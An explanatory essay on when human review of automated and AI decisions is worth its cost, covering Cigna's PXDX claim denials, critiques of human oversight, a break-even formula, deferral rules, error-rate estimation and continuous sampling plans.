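In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, described how the insurer Cigna reviewed some of its claims. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. An algorithm compared claims with the list and flagged mismatches for denial. The denials then went to Cigna's doctors to sign. The algorithm only matched codes, which doesn't require modern AI, but the process was structured as an approval gate.

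Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for those two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

The arrangement clearly meets only one of the four conditions. The reviewers were doctors, so they were competent, at least in general. According to former employees, they did not see patient records, so they lacked the information. They also plainly lacked the time. Their authority is harder to judge. They signed the denials and presumably could have refused, but Cigna sent them claims in batches and gave them a monthly scorecard of how many they had cleared. If the reporting is right, their d and f were both close to zero,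 and the doctors made almost no difference to who got paid.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had found the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor suspected. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have shown one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without anyone opening the patient's file.

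These figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that requiring a manual review of each would be an "administrative hassle". Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, and said patients have already received their care before the review. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The error rate might have been low, but with so little review and so few appeals, Cigna had little way to find out.

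The system's legality is also unsettled. A former Cigna official said that the company's lawyers had approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law, and a former California insurance commissioner doubted that reviews lasting seconds could meet that state's standard of a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation. Two members of Cigna health plans later sued over the system in a federal court in California, as The Hospitalist reported. The question would be easier under the reasoning in SCHUFA, because the match against the list would count as the decision if the doctors followed it in practically every case.

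The case also shows that mandatory review can protect people by making denials expensive. Muney explained that an ordinary denial could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna used to pay small claims without checking them. Bulk signatures removed that cost. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a doctor had needed to read each file properly, denying those claims might have cost more than paying them. This protection does not depend on the doctor catching any errors, but it also applies to claims that an insurer would be right to deny.

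### The objection that people cannot do the job

Enforcing the four conditions would have stopped Cigna's arrangement, but Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight policies have more basic flaws. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and identifies two. First, people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Experiments show that they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. Second, by relying on this oversight, the policies legitimise systems that are too flawed to use. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable benefits algorithm by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision, even though the caseworker does not make the algorithm any better.

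On this view, having a reviewer can be worse than having none. If the law banned the benefits algorithm unless it was accurate enough to run alone, the agency would have to fix it or give it up. A law that permits the algorithm as long as someone checks the results lets the agency hire checkers instead. Dinstein and Kim, writing from inside the industry, similarly warn that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security and may compound the machine's errors.

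*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines what happens to the human checker when an automated system fails. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who were used to supervising it had to fly by hand with confusing instruments. They received much of the blame, although the design of the automation had left them with little practice at taking over.

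Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, and van Terheyden at first suspected that the doctor who signed his had been careless. She had denied about 60,000 claims that month. The doctors deserve more of the blame than Elish's pilots do, because they were licensed professionals who signed knowingly, month after month, without the pressure of a sudden emergency. But a patient who complained only about the doctor would have overlooked the people who designed the process.

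One reply to Green and Elish is that somebody has to be answerable, and that naming the person who decides makes an appeal possible. In SCHUFA, OQ had nobody to argue with, because the agency said that the bank had decided and the bank could not explain the score. This is a good argument for making one organisation responsible for each decision but, as with hiring, it may be enough to have a person available on appeal. Van Terheyden had a doctor's name from the start, but he got no help until an outsider read the file.

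Another reply is that lawmakers can tie the duty to tested performance. They could require an organisation to show, before it relies on reviewers, that those reviewers catch a stated share of the system's errors without overturning too many sound decisions. Under a similar proposal from Green, agencies would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review the case. Taking this approach means accepting much of Green's criticism and no longer assuming that a person's presence is a safeguard in itself.

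The AI Act could partly support a testing requirement, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could interpret that as requiring test results. The rest of the article gives less support. It covers overseers' awareness of automation bias, but overseers who are fully aware of the bias may still suffer from it. A test would not give a rejected patient a hearing, so an insurer might also need an independent reviewer who can hear appeals and approve payment.

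## Working out whether a review is worth its cost

Where no law requires a person to take part, an organisation has to decide which AI decisions are worth reviewing. The answer depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer would catch, and what the review costs. A short formula combines these quantities, and even rough estimates can show that an approval step is in the wrong place.

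### Grading the stakes

The stakes of a decision depend on how severe a mistake would be, how many people it would affect and how easily it could be reversed. They also depend on how soon somebody would notice the mistake, because many mistakes do more damage the longer they last.

| Question | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | An awkward headline | A wrongful arrest |
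| How many people does it affect? | One user's calendar | Every customer of a bank |
| Can someone undo it? | A file moved to the Trash | A file deleted permanently |
| How soon would someone notice? | A software test fails within minutes | A rejected applicant never learns why |

Suppose a faulty code change overcharges 200 customers of an online shop by $1 each per day. The customers lose $200 if someone notices on the first day, and $6,000 if nobody notices for a month. If the shop can refund everyone, the lasting loss is the cost of handling the refunds plus some lost trust. Noticing early hardly helps with a leaked medical record, because most of the harm happens at once.

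People often overestimate how much they can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility. An action counts as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Being able to delete a public post therefore doesn't make it fully reversible. Of 536 software tools that agents can use, 203 did more than read information, and the paper's draft ratings put 115 of those in the least reversible class. These ratings are uncertain. One author checked 148 of them with AI assistance, agreed with 75 and rated 67 as less reversible than the draft did.

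Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity. Nobody can unsend a birthday greeting, but a badly worded one does little harm.

### Forbid, allow or ask

Designers of AI agents often turn these grades into a three-way rule like the one in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. The prohibitions apply first, then the permissions, and a person decides whatever is left. An agent that tidies a user's folders might be forbidden to touch system files, free to move documents to the Trash, and required to ask before deleting anything permanently. A forbidden action stays forbidden even if it also matches a permission, and an action that nobody foresaw goes to a person. Finer categories reduce the number of safe actions that people have to approve, but categories that are too fine make the rules hard to maintain.

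*A2H* (2026) proposes a protocol for communication between agents and people in which an agent asks for a human when its confidence is low, when an action is irreversible, or when the agent is stuck. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) adds that the more severe an action is, the more confidence an agent should need to act alone.

Letting the agent grade the stakes itself is risky. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that were meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent either moved an image to the Trash or deleted it permanently. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points, although about half of these pairs also changed something else. All the models stopped to ask less often when they carried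 out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But three models followed written rules almost perfectly, which is a good reason to write the rules down.

Written rules can still produce too many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted 1,904 points at which the agent would have stopped for approval. To decide which stops to keep, a designer has to weigh the benefits of each against its drawbacks.

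### The threshold for a single case

The comparison uses the model's error rate (p) and the reviewer's detection rate (d) and false rejection rate (f), along with three costs:

- **L** is the loss if a wrong proposal goes through.
- **B** is the loss if the reviewer rejects a right one.
- **c** is the cost of the review, including delay.

Without review, the expected loss per case is p·L. With review, it has three parts: p(1 − d)L from the errors that the reviewer misses, (1 − p)f·B from the sound proposals that the reviewer rejects, and c. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the expected gain from review:

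gain = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

The gain is positive, so the review pays, when

p > (c + f·B) / (d·L + f·B)

This assumes that the organisation corrects every error the reviewer catches, at no further cost. If each correction costs k, then L − k replaces L in both formulas. Reviewers may also notice an error but fail to correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of food-benefit payments in the US. AI-directed review brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target when reviewers corrected every genuine error that the AI flagged, but only 17 when they corrected 60% of them, and the failed corrections still took up review time. The detection rate in the formula should therefore count only errors that are caught and corrected.

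To illustrate the threshold with invented values, suppose a review takes one minute of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour, so c = $0.50. Suppose also that rejecting a sound proposal costs B = $1, and that the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound proposals (f = 0.05).

| Loss if an error passes (L) | Detection rate (d) | Review pays if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.8 | 3.4% |
| $2,000 | 0.8 | 0.03% |
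| $20 | 0.136 | about 20% |

In the first row, each review yields a net gain of about 25 cents if the model is wrong 5% of the time, but a net loss of about 23 cents if it is wrong only 2% of the time. In the second row, catching an error is worth a hundred times as much and review costs the same, so the threshold falls to about a hundredth of its first-row value. In the third row, the reviewer catches only about a sixth as many errors for the same money, so the model has to be wrong about six times as often before review pays. Detection rates can fall this far when errors are rare and reviewers stop expecting them. If reviewers catch no errors (d = 0), which may have been roughly the case at Cigna, review never pays, however large the loss from an error.

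The loss from rejecting sound proposals can matter just as much. If B were $50 instead of $1, the threshold in the first row would rise from 3.4% to about 16%. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) includes the value of blocked legitimate payments when calculating the break-even cost of a review.

The cost c includes interruption and waiting as well as wages, so it is easy to underestimate. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines how people use OpenClaw, an AI agent. Users did not mind watching the agent or checking its work before or after a run, but they objected when it asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they could not answer. An agent can reduce the number of questions by looking for the answer itself. In the mathematical model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent asks at once when the cost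 of asking is low, but searches up to six times first when the cost is high.

d also depends on how long reviewers choose to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error in a draft, if there is one. Fixing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it takes up 600 minutes later. Checking saves time on average only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from about four minutes when 2% of drafts are wrong to about nine when 5% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because a worker who knows that the model is better spends less time checking. Improving the model therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the error rate falls below 0.85%. This theoretical result assumes a perfectly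 informed worker, and real workers may misjudge how good the model is.

The formula treats each case separately, so it understates the value of review when errors spread. An agent that misreads a customer's address may use the wrong address in ten later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the harm from an unreviewed action as growing with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In one example, the harm from a single action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, so review would not be worth the cost if errors did not spread. Because they do, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

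### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Research on thresholds like this one goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a pattern recognition paper by C. K. Chow that describes the best rule for when a program that sorts items into categories should decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, the program declines when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that if declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The formula above reduces to Chow's rule if the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0), because the threshold is then c/L. In the $20 example, that would be 2.5% instead of 3.4%.

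Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, which a model's stated confidence may not provide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases that are ambiguous from cases that are unlike anything in the training data. A moderation model might be unsure whether a post is sarcastic and send it to a person. But it might also confidently misread slang newer than its training data, and no one would review that post.

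An elaborate estimate of risk can do worse than a simple one. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested several rules on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and that a false alarm costs as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, a day predicted to be safe is worth reviewing if the chance of error is above 1%, and a day predicted to be warm only if the chance is above 33%. Their estimator, which combined six kinds of signal, was slightly better than the model's confidence at identifying likely errors. But over 1,208 test days it cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule, partly because it sent more days to a reviewer. An older rule of thumb reviewed three-quarters of the days and cost 1.244,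 about twice as much as a cost-adjusted automatic system with no reviewer (0.596).

Chow's rule assumes that handing over a case has a fixed cost. "Learning to defer" also accounts for how good the person is at that kind of case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best policy gives each case to whichever of the model or the expert is more likely to be right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states that if the expert's time has a cost, the model should hand over a case only when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than that cost. Mozannar and Sontag also train the model and the handover rule together, so the model can concentrate on cases the expert finds difficult.

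At an approval gate, by contrast, the person judges a proposal instead of deciding from scratch, so their d and f can't be inferred from their accuracy when working alone. The two kinds of error are also rarely equally bad. Suppose the model is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer has d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, as before. As in the earlier hiring example, review increases the share of wrong outcomes, here from 3% to about 5.5%. But if approving a wrong proposal costs $2,000 and rejecting a correct one costs $1, the gate cuts the expected cost per case from $60 to about $12.55.

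### Reviewing part of a case

A reviewer does not have to check every part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study which parts to send to a person, a problem they call optimal human dispatching. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. They then calculated which aspects were most worth a human judgement for predicting the average score the paper's reviewers had given it.

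In their simplest version, the value of asking a person about one aspect is the product of two quantities:

value = (predictive relevance)² × (variation that the AI cannot explain)

The first quantity is how strongly the final score is related to the part of human judgements of the aspect that the AI's scores don't predict. The second is how much that part varies from paper to paper. If an AI rates every paper's clarity one point too high, a person would add little, because the papers are still in the right order. A person could add much more when the AI gives almost every paper the same score for rigour.

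Human judgements of three aspects chosen this way gave predictions about as good as human judgements of all ten. Using scores from GPT-5-mini, the predictions were off from the average reviewer score by 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 for the full human review. Predictions from the AI's scores alone were off by about 0.70. The three aspects chosen were always the rigour of the claims and evidence, originality, and significance. Choosing two or three aspects at random increased the error by 0.08 to 0.17 points. Choosing the two on which the AI and the reviewer seemed most likely to disagree was clearly worse too, because a disagreement may have little effect on the final score.

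The study probably overstates how well this would work. The researchers had an AI extract judgements of each aspect from old reviews, rather than asking reviewers to judge the aspects separately, and the same reviews supplied the scores they were predicting. When they predicted the scores of other reviewers instead, three aspects still closed 89% to 94% of the gap between the AI alone and a full review. Tan and colleagues do not claim that the method saves hours, since a reviewer has to read the paper anyway.

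The method also never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed. A rule based on variation cannot detect the value of a check that rarely finds a problem but matters greatly when it does. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations choose in advance some aspects that a person must always review, and give a random sample of cases a full review.

### When reviewers run out of time

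A review can be worth doing and still not happen because nobody has time for it. If a model makes 1,000 proposals a day and each takes two minutes to review, the work takes 2,000 minutes. Four reviewers with six hours each have only 1,440. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that some cases must then go unreviewed, or each must get less attention. It cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners searched less and granted more patents when promotion left them less time per application, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

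It is better to choose which cases to review than to hurry through all of them. If every review takes equally long, the best choice is the cases with the largest expected gains, as Yu and colleagues prove. If some take longer, a good approach is to rank cases by expected gain per minute. In this invented example, d, f, B and the reviewer's wage are the same as before:

| Kind of case | Error rate | Loss if an error passes | Minutes per review | Gain per review | Gain per minute |
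|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% | $20 | 1 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Intermediate | 10% | $50 | 2 | $2.96 | $1.48 |
| Serious | 1% | $2,000 | 10 | $10.95 | $1.10 |

In one hour, a reviewer could check 6 serious cases, for a gain of about $66, or 30 intermediate ones, for about $89. The intermediate cases should therefore come first, followed by the serious ones if time remains. In this order, each additional hour of review is worth no more than the one before, so a manager considering hiring another reviewer should look at the gain from checking cases that currently go unreviewed, not the average gain.

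Sending a case to a busy reviewer also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of a review. If a reviewer finishes one case per hour and each waiting case costs $1 per hour, clearing a queue of 10 costs $55 in waiting, and clearing a queue of 20 costs $210. The threshold for sending a case to review should therefore rise as the queue grows. In the paper's model, the AI's answer goes out unchecked when the queue is full. At an approval gate, the action waits instead, so having too few reviewers leads to delay rather than unchecked errors, unless managers tell the reviewers to hurry.

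### Comparing a person with the next best check

The comparison so far has been between a human reviewer and no check at all. A second model, a delay or an undo button could often prevent some of the same losses for less money.

In the $20 case with a 5% error rate, human review gains 25 cents per case. Suppose a **second model** costs one cent per case, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly blocks 2% of the sound proposals. It gains about 57 cents per case. Only about 2.1% of the proposals it passes are still wrong, which is below the 3.4% threshold, so adding a person would lose money. If each error loses $2,000, the threshold is 0.03%, far below 2.1%, so using both is worth the cost.

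This calculation overstates the benefit of the second model if both models tend to make the same mistakes. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) also warns that a reviewing model may replace a correct decision with a wrong one. How thoroughly it checks can depend on the error rate it expects from the first model. Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in business briefs that another AI had drafted. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. The share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%.

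An **undo button** reduces L instead of p. Suppose someone notices 90% of the errors in time and can reverse each for $2, while the rest still cost $20. The average loss per error falls to $3.80, and human approval pays only if the model is wrong more than about 18% of the time. This works for moving files, but often fails for actions that involve other people. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that runs on a language model, notes that some services can undo an action only for a limited time, and others can undo the action but not the payment. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase changes that a colleague has made since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a way to reverse past changes in only 27 of 435 publications.

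A delay before the action takes effect gives someone a chance to cancel it. A bank might hold a large transfer for a day and notify the customer. This takes little staff time, but it prevents errors only if the customer reads the message in time, and it holds up every legitimate large transfer by a day.

### Losses without a price

Some people will object that a wrongful arrest has no price, so the whole calculation is improper. The formula can meet part of this objection because it also works in reverse. Instead of choosing L, an organisation can calculate the value of L at which review starts to pay:

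L = (c + (1 − p)·f·B) / (p·d)

Lijo recommends reporting this kind of break-even figure so that readers can apply their own values. Suppose a face-matching system proposes arrests and is wrong 1% of the time. A detective's review costs $50, d is 0.8, f is 0.05, and wrongly rejecting a sound match costs $1,000. The review is then worth its cost if a wrongful arrest is worse than losing about $12,400. Most people would agree that it is, so they can agree on the review without setting an exact price on a wrongful arrest.

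The break-even figure is less decisive if rejecting a sound match is also very harmful. If B is $100,000 because the suspect might hurt somebody, the figure rises to about $625,000. People then have to decide how a wrongful arrest compares with leaving a dangerous person free, which no formula can settle.

The objection is also right that a total can hide a serious harm. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that any weighted average has this weakness. If correct identification makes up 10% of the score, a system that always identifies the wrong person but does everything else perfectly scores 90%, and beats one that is 85% right at everything. Lonkar instead sets a maximum rate for each critical error, then minimises cost among the arrangements that stay within those limits. If no arrangement does, the system may not act without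 review.

Setting the maximum rate of wrongful arrests still involves a trade-off. Moving from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 takes money and time that could prevent other harms, so whoever chooses the limit accepts some wrongful arrests in order to use those resources elsewhere. But the limit does stop an agency from offsetting wrongful arrests against savings on paperwork. Someone who believes that people have a right to a human decision before an arrest can require review even where it prevents no errors, because their argument is about what the person is owed rather than about losses.

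Treating the loss as infinite would not protect suspects any better. The threshold for requiring review would fall to zero for any reviewer who catches any errors, so review by an officer who notices one bad match in a thousand would be as justified as review by one who notices eight in ten.

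## Measuring the model and adjusting the amount of review

To compare its model with the threshold for review, an organisation needs to know how often the model is wrong. It has to measure this error rate, p, on cases that a person has judged, and p can change whenever the model or the work it does changes. A sensible plan is to check everything at first, check less as good results build up, and return to full checking when those results no longer apply.

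### Error rates for each kind of case

To estimate p, someone draws a random sample of the model's proposals, works out the right answer for each, and counts the mismatches. They should decide on their answer before they see the model's, to avoid automation bias.

An overall error rate can hide a serious weakness in one group of cases. Suppose a moderation model judges 9,500 posts in English and 500 in Swahili, and misjudges 1% of the English posts and 21% of the Swahili ones. It makes 95 + 105 = 200 errors in 10,000 posts, so its overall error rate is 2%. A random sample of 300 posts would include only about 15 in Swahili, with about three errors, which a manager could easily attribute to chance. It would be better to check 150 posts in each language and, if an overall rate is needed, weight each result by that language's share of posts.

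In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found large gaps between categories even in leading models. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and a model's strictest score was its chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each. On this measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% overall, which is a poor guide to its performance on either mathematical and rule-following tasks (97.5%) or tasks about images (69.9%).

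A reviewer's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to where a model will fail. In the same study, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in images, but these were among the models' weakest categories. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. An organisation therefore has to measure each category instead of guessing which ones are safe.

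An organization can divide cases only so finely, because each category needs its own sample. With many categories, a few will look good or bad by chance. It makes sense to separate cases where there is reason to expect the model's performance to differ, such as by language, image quality or type of rule, and to combine the rest.

These estimates assume that the person checking is always right. If the checker has a detection rate d and a false rejection rate f, the share of proposals they reject is

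r = p·d + (1 − p)·f

Solving for the error rate gives

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

If a reviewer rejects 80% of wrong proposals (d = 0.8) and 5% of right ones (f = 0.05), and rejects 8.75% of all proposals, then the model is wrong 5% of the time. The correction fails if d and f are equal, as they probably were at Cigna, because the reviewer then rejects the same share of proposals however often the model is wrong.

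### How many clean cases are enough

If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, the model's error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. It holds because a model with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting n independent cases right, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below about 1% takes 300 cases without an error, and showing that it is below about 0.1% takes 3,000.

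A few errors raise the requirement considerably:

| Errors found in n cases | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Cases needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

An organisation can use these limits to decide when it has enough evidence to stop reviewing. In the earlier example with a $20 loss per error, review was worth its cost if the error rate was above 3.4%, so about 88 cases in a row without an error would justify stopping. With a $2,000 loss, the threshold was about 0.034%, and it would take about 8,700 cases without an error. Many organisations will never see that many cases of one kind. For rare, serious decisions, a good record may be too short to justify removing human approval, however good the model is.

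If reviewers catch only a fraction d of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after n cases with no errors found becomes 3/(d·n). Finding no errors in 100 cases puts the error rate below 3% if the reviewer catches every error, but only below about 22% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of them.

The cases also have to be different from one another. Asking a model the same question 3,000 times shows how reliably it answers that question, but very little about how it will answer others. In repeated tests by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all 16 answers in a group right. If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only about 61% of groups. The actual figure is higher because models consistently get some questions right and others wrong.

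Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. An organisation can find the first kind by testing once and then send similar cases to a person. With the second kind, a model can answer correctly in a test and fail the following week. A model's success on one case is also weak evidence that it will handle a very similar one. Among the top 12 models, when a model failed on any of the four variants in a group, it usually failed on just one.

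Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores do not estimate how often these models are wrong in ordinary work.

### When a model's confidence can choose the cases

A model's confidence could help an organisation decide which cases a person should see, if it predicts the model's errors well. **Calibration** is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. To test this, an organisation groups past cases by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

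This invented example describes a well-calibrated model:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 90% to 99% | 1,500 | 120 | 8% |
| Below 90% | 500 | 140 | 28% |

The overall error rate is 3%. With the costs from the $20 example, reviewing all 10,000 cases would lose about $690, because the model makes too few errors to justify reviewing every case. Reviewing only the 2,000 cases below 99% confidence would gain about $3,070, since they contain 260 of the 300 errors.

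Good calibration alone don't make a model's confidence useful for choosing which cases to review. A model that is right 97% of the time and reports 97% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its identical scores can't help separate likely errors from other cases. A model that always overstates its confidence by ten points can still be useful if its errors fall mostly among its lower scores. The organisation would then set the cut-off using the error rate it measured in each range of scores, rather than the model's reported confidence.

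The organisation can therefore use the model's confidence to choose which cases skip review if it has measured the error rate among recent high-confidence cases of the same kind and found it below the threshold. It also needs to keep checking a random sample of these cases, because otherwise it could not tell when the model had become confidently wrong about something new.

A model's refusal to answer can also be a signal for human review, but models differ greatly in how often they decline questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the figure was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a company sent questions to a person whenever the model declined,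 the person would see nearly all of the questions Argon could not answer but fewer than half of those Astra could not. These figures are not overall error rates, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess at or decline.

Cautious wording is harder to interpret. When Anthropic's models failed a question in *Humanity's First Exam*, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, and a model that always hedges would not help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones.

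Fixed rules can require human review where relying on the model's confidence would be too risky. In a Utah pilot run by the company Legion, an AI system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. These rules apply even when the system is confident that a renewal is appropriate, but the system still has to detect the warning signs.

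### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a rule for changing the amount of inspection on a production line. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the original version, known as CSP-1. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row have no defects. After that, the inspector checks only a fraction of the items, chosen at random, and goes back to checking every item as soon as one has a defect.

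The same rule can govern an AI model's decisions. The formulas below call the sampled fraction s and assume that errors occur independently at a constant rate p. The average number of cases in a period of full checking is

u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p·(1 − p)ⁱ)

and the average number that pass during a period of sampling is

v = 1 / (s·p)

The reviewer checks all of the u cases and a fraction s of the v cases, so the share checked in the long run is

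F = (u + s·v) / (u + v) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁱ)

With i = 100, s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, full checking lasts for about 173 cases on average, because errors often interrupt a run before it reaches 100. Sampling then lasts for about 1,000 cases, of which the reviewer checks about 100. In total, the reviewer checks about 273 of 1,173 cases, or 23%. At an error rate of 5%, full checking lasts for about 3,360 cases because clean runs of 100 are rare. Sampling lasts for only about 200 cases, so the reviewer checks 95% of cases overall.

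If reviewers correct every error in the decisions they check, a share p(1 − F) of all decisions still goes out wrong. This share is about 0.8% when the model's error rate is 1%, and about 0.25% when the error rate is 5%, because reviewers check much more of the worse model's work. It peaks at about 1.1%, when the error rate is about 2%. The organisation can therefore set a long-run limit on errors without knowing p in advance. Raising i to 300 would lower the limit to about 0.4%, but reviewers would then check 69% of cases from a model with a 1% error rate.

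These are long-run averages. Mayureesawan simulated production runs of different lengths and found that the formulas for CSP-1 were very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000 items. A shorter run can involve much more or much less checking than F predicts.

AI errors also tend to come in clusters. When a new slang term appears, a moderation model may misread every post that uses it, so the error rate jumps from one day to the next. Whatever the new error rate is, the model will make an average of 1/(s·d) errors by the time a reviewer catches one. With a 10% sample (s = 0.1) and a perfect reviewer (d = 1), that is ten errors. A 10% sample is therefore suitable only where the organisation could accept about ten errors before it reacts, which may be true of misfiled documents but not of wrongful arrests.

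Each kind of case needs its own review plan. If English and Swahili posts shared one, the model's errors on Swahili posts would force reviewers to recheck English posts, and long runs of correct decisions on English posts would reduce the checking of Swahili posts.

### What happens when reviewers miss errors

Dodge's formulas assume that inspectors recognise every defect. If reviewers miss some errors, the plan responds to the rate they report, which can be much lower than the true rate. Replacing p with r, the share of cases the reviewer rejects, adapts the formula for F to imperfect reviewers. The next table assumes that reviewers never reject a sound proposal, so r = p·d.

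| True error rate | Detection rate (d) | Share of cases checked | Share of decisions that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 23% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1 | 95% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.136 | 18% | 4.9% |

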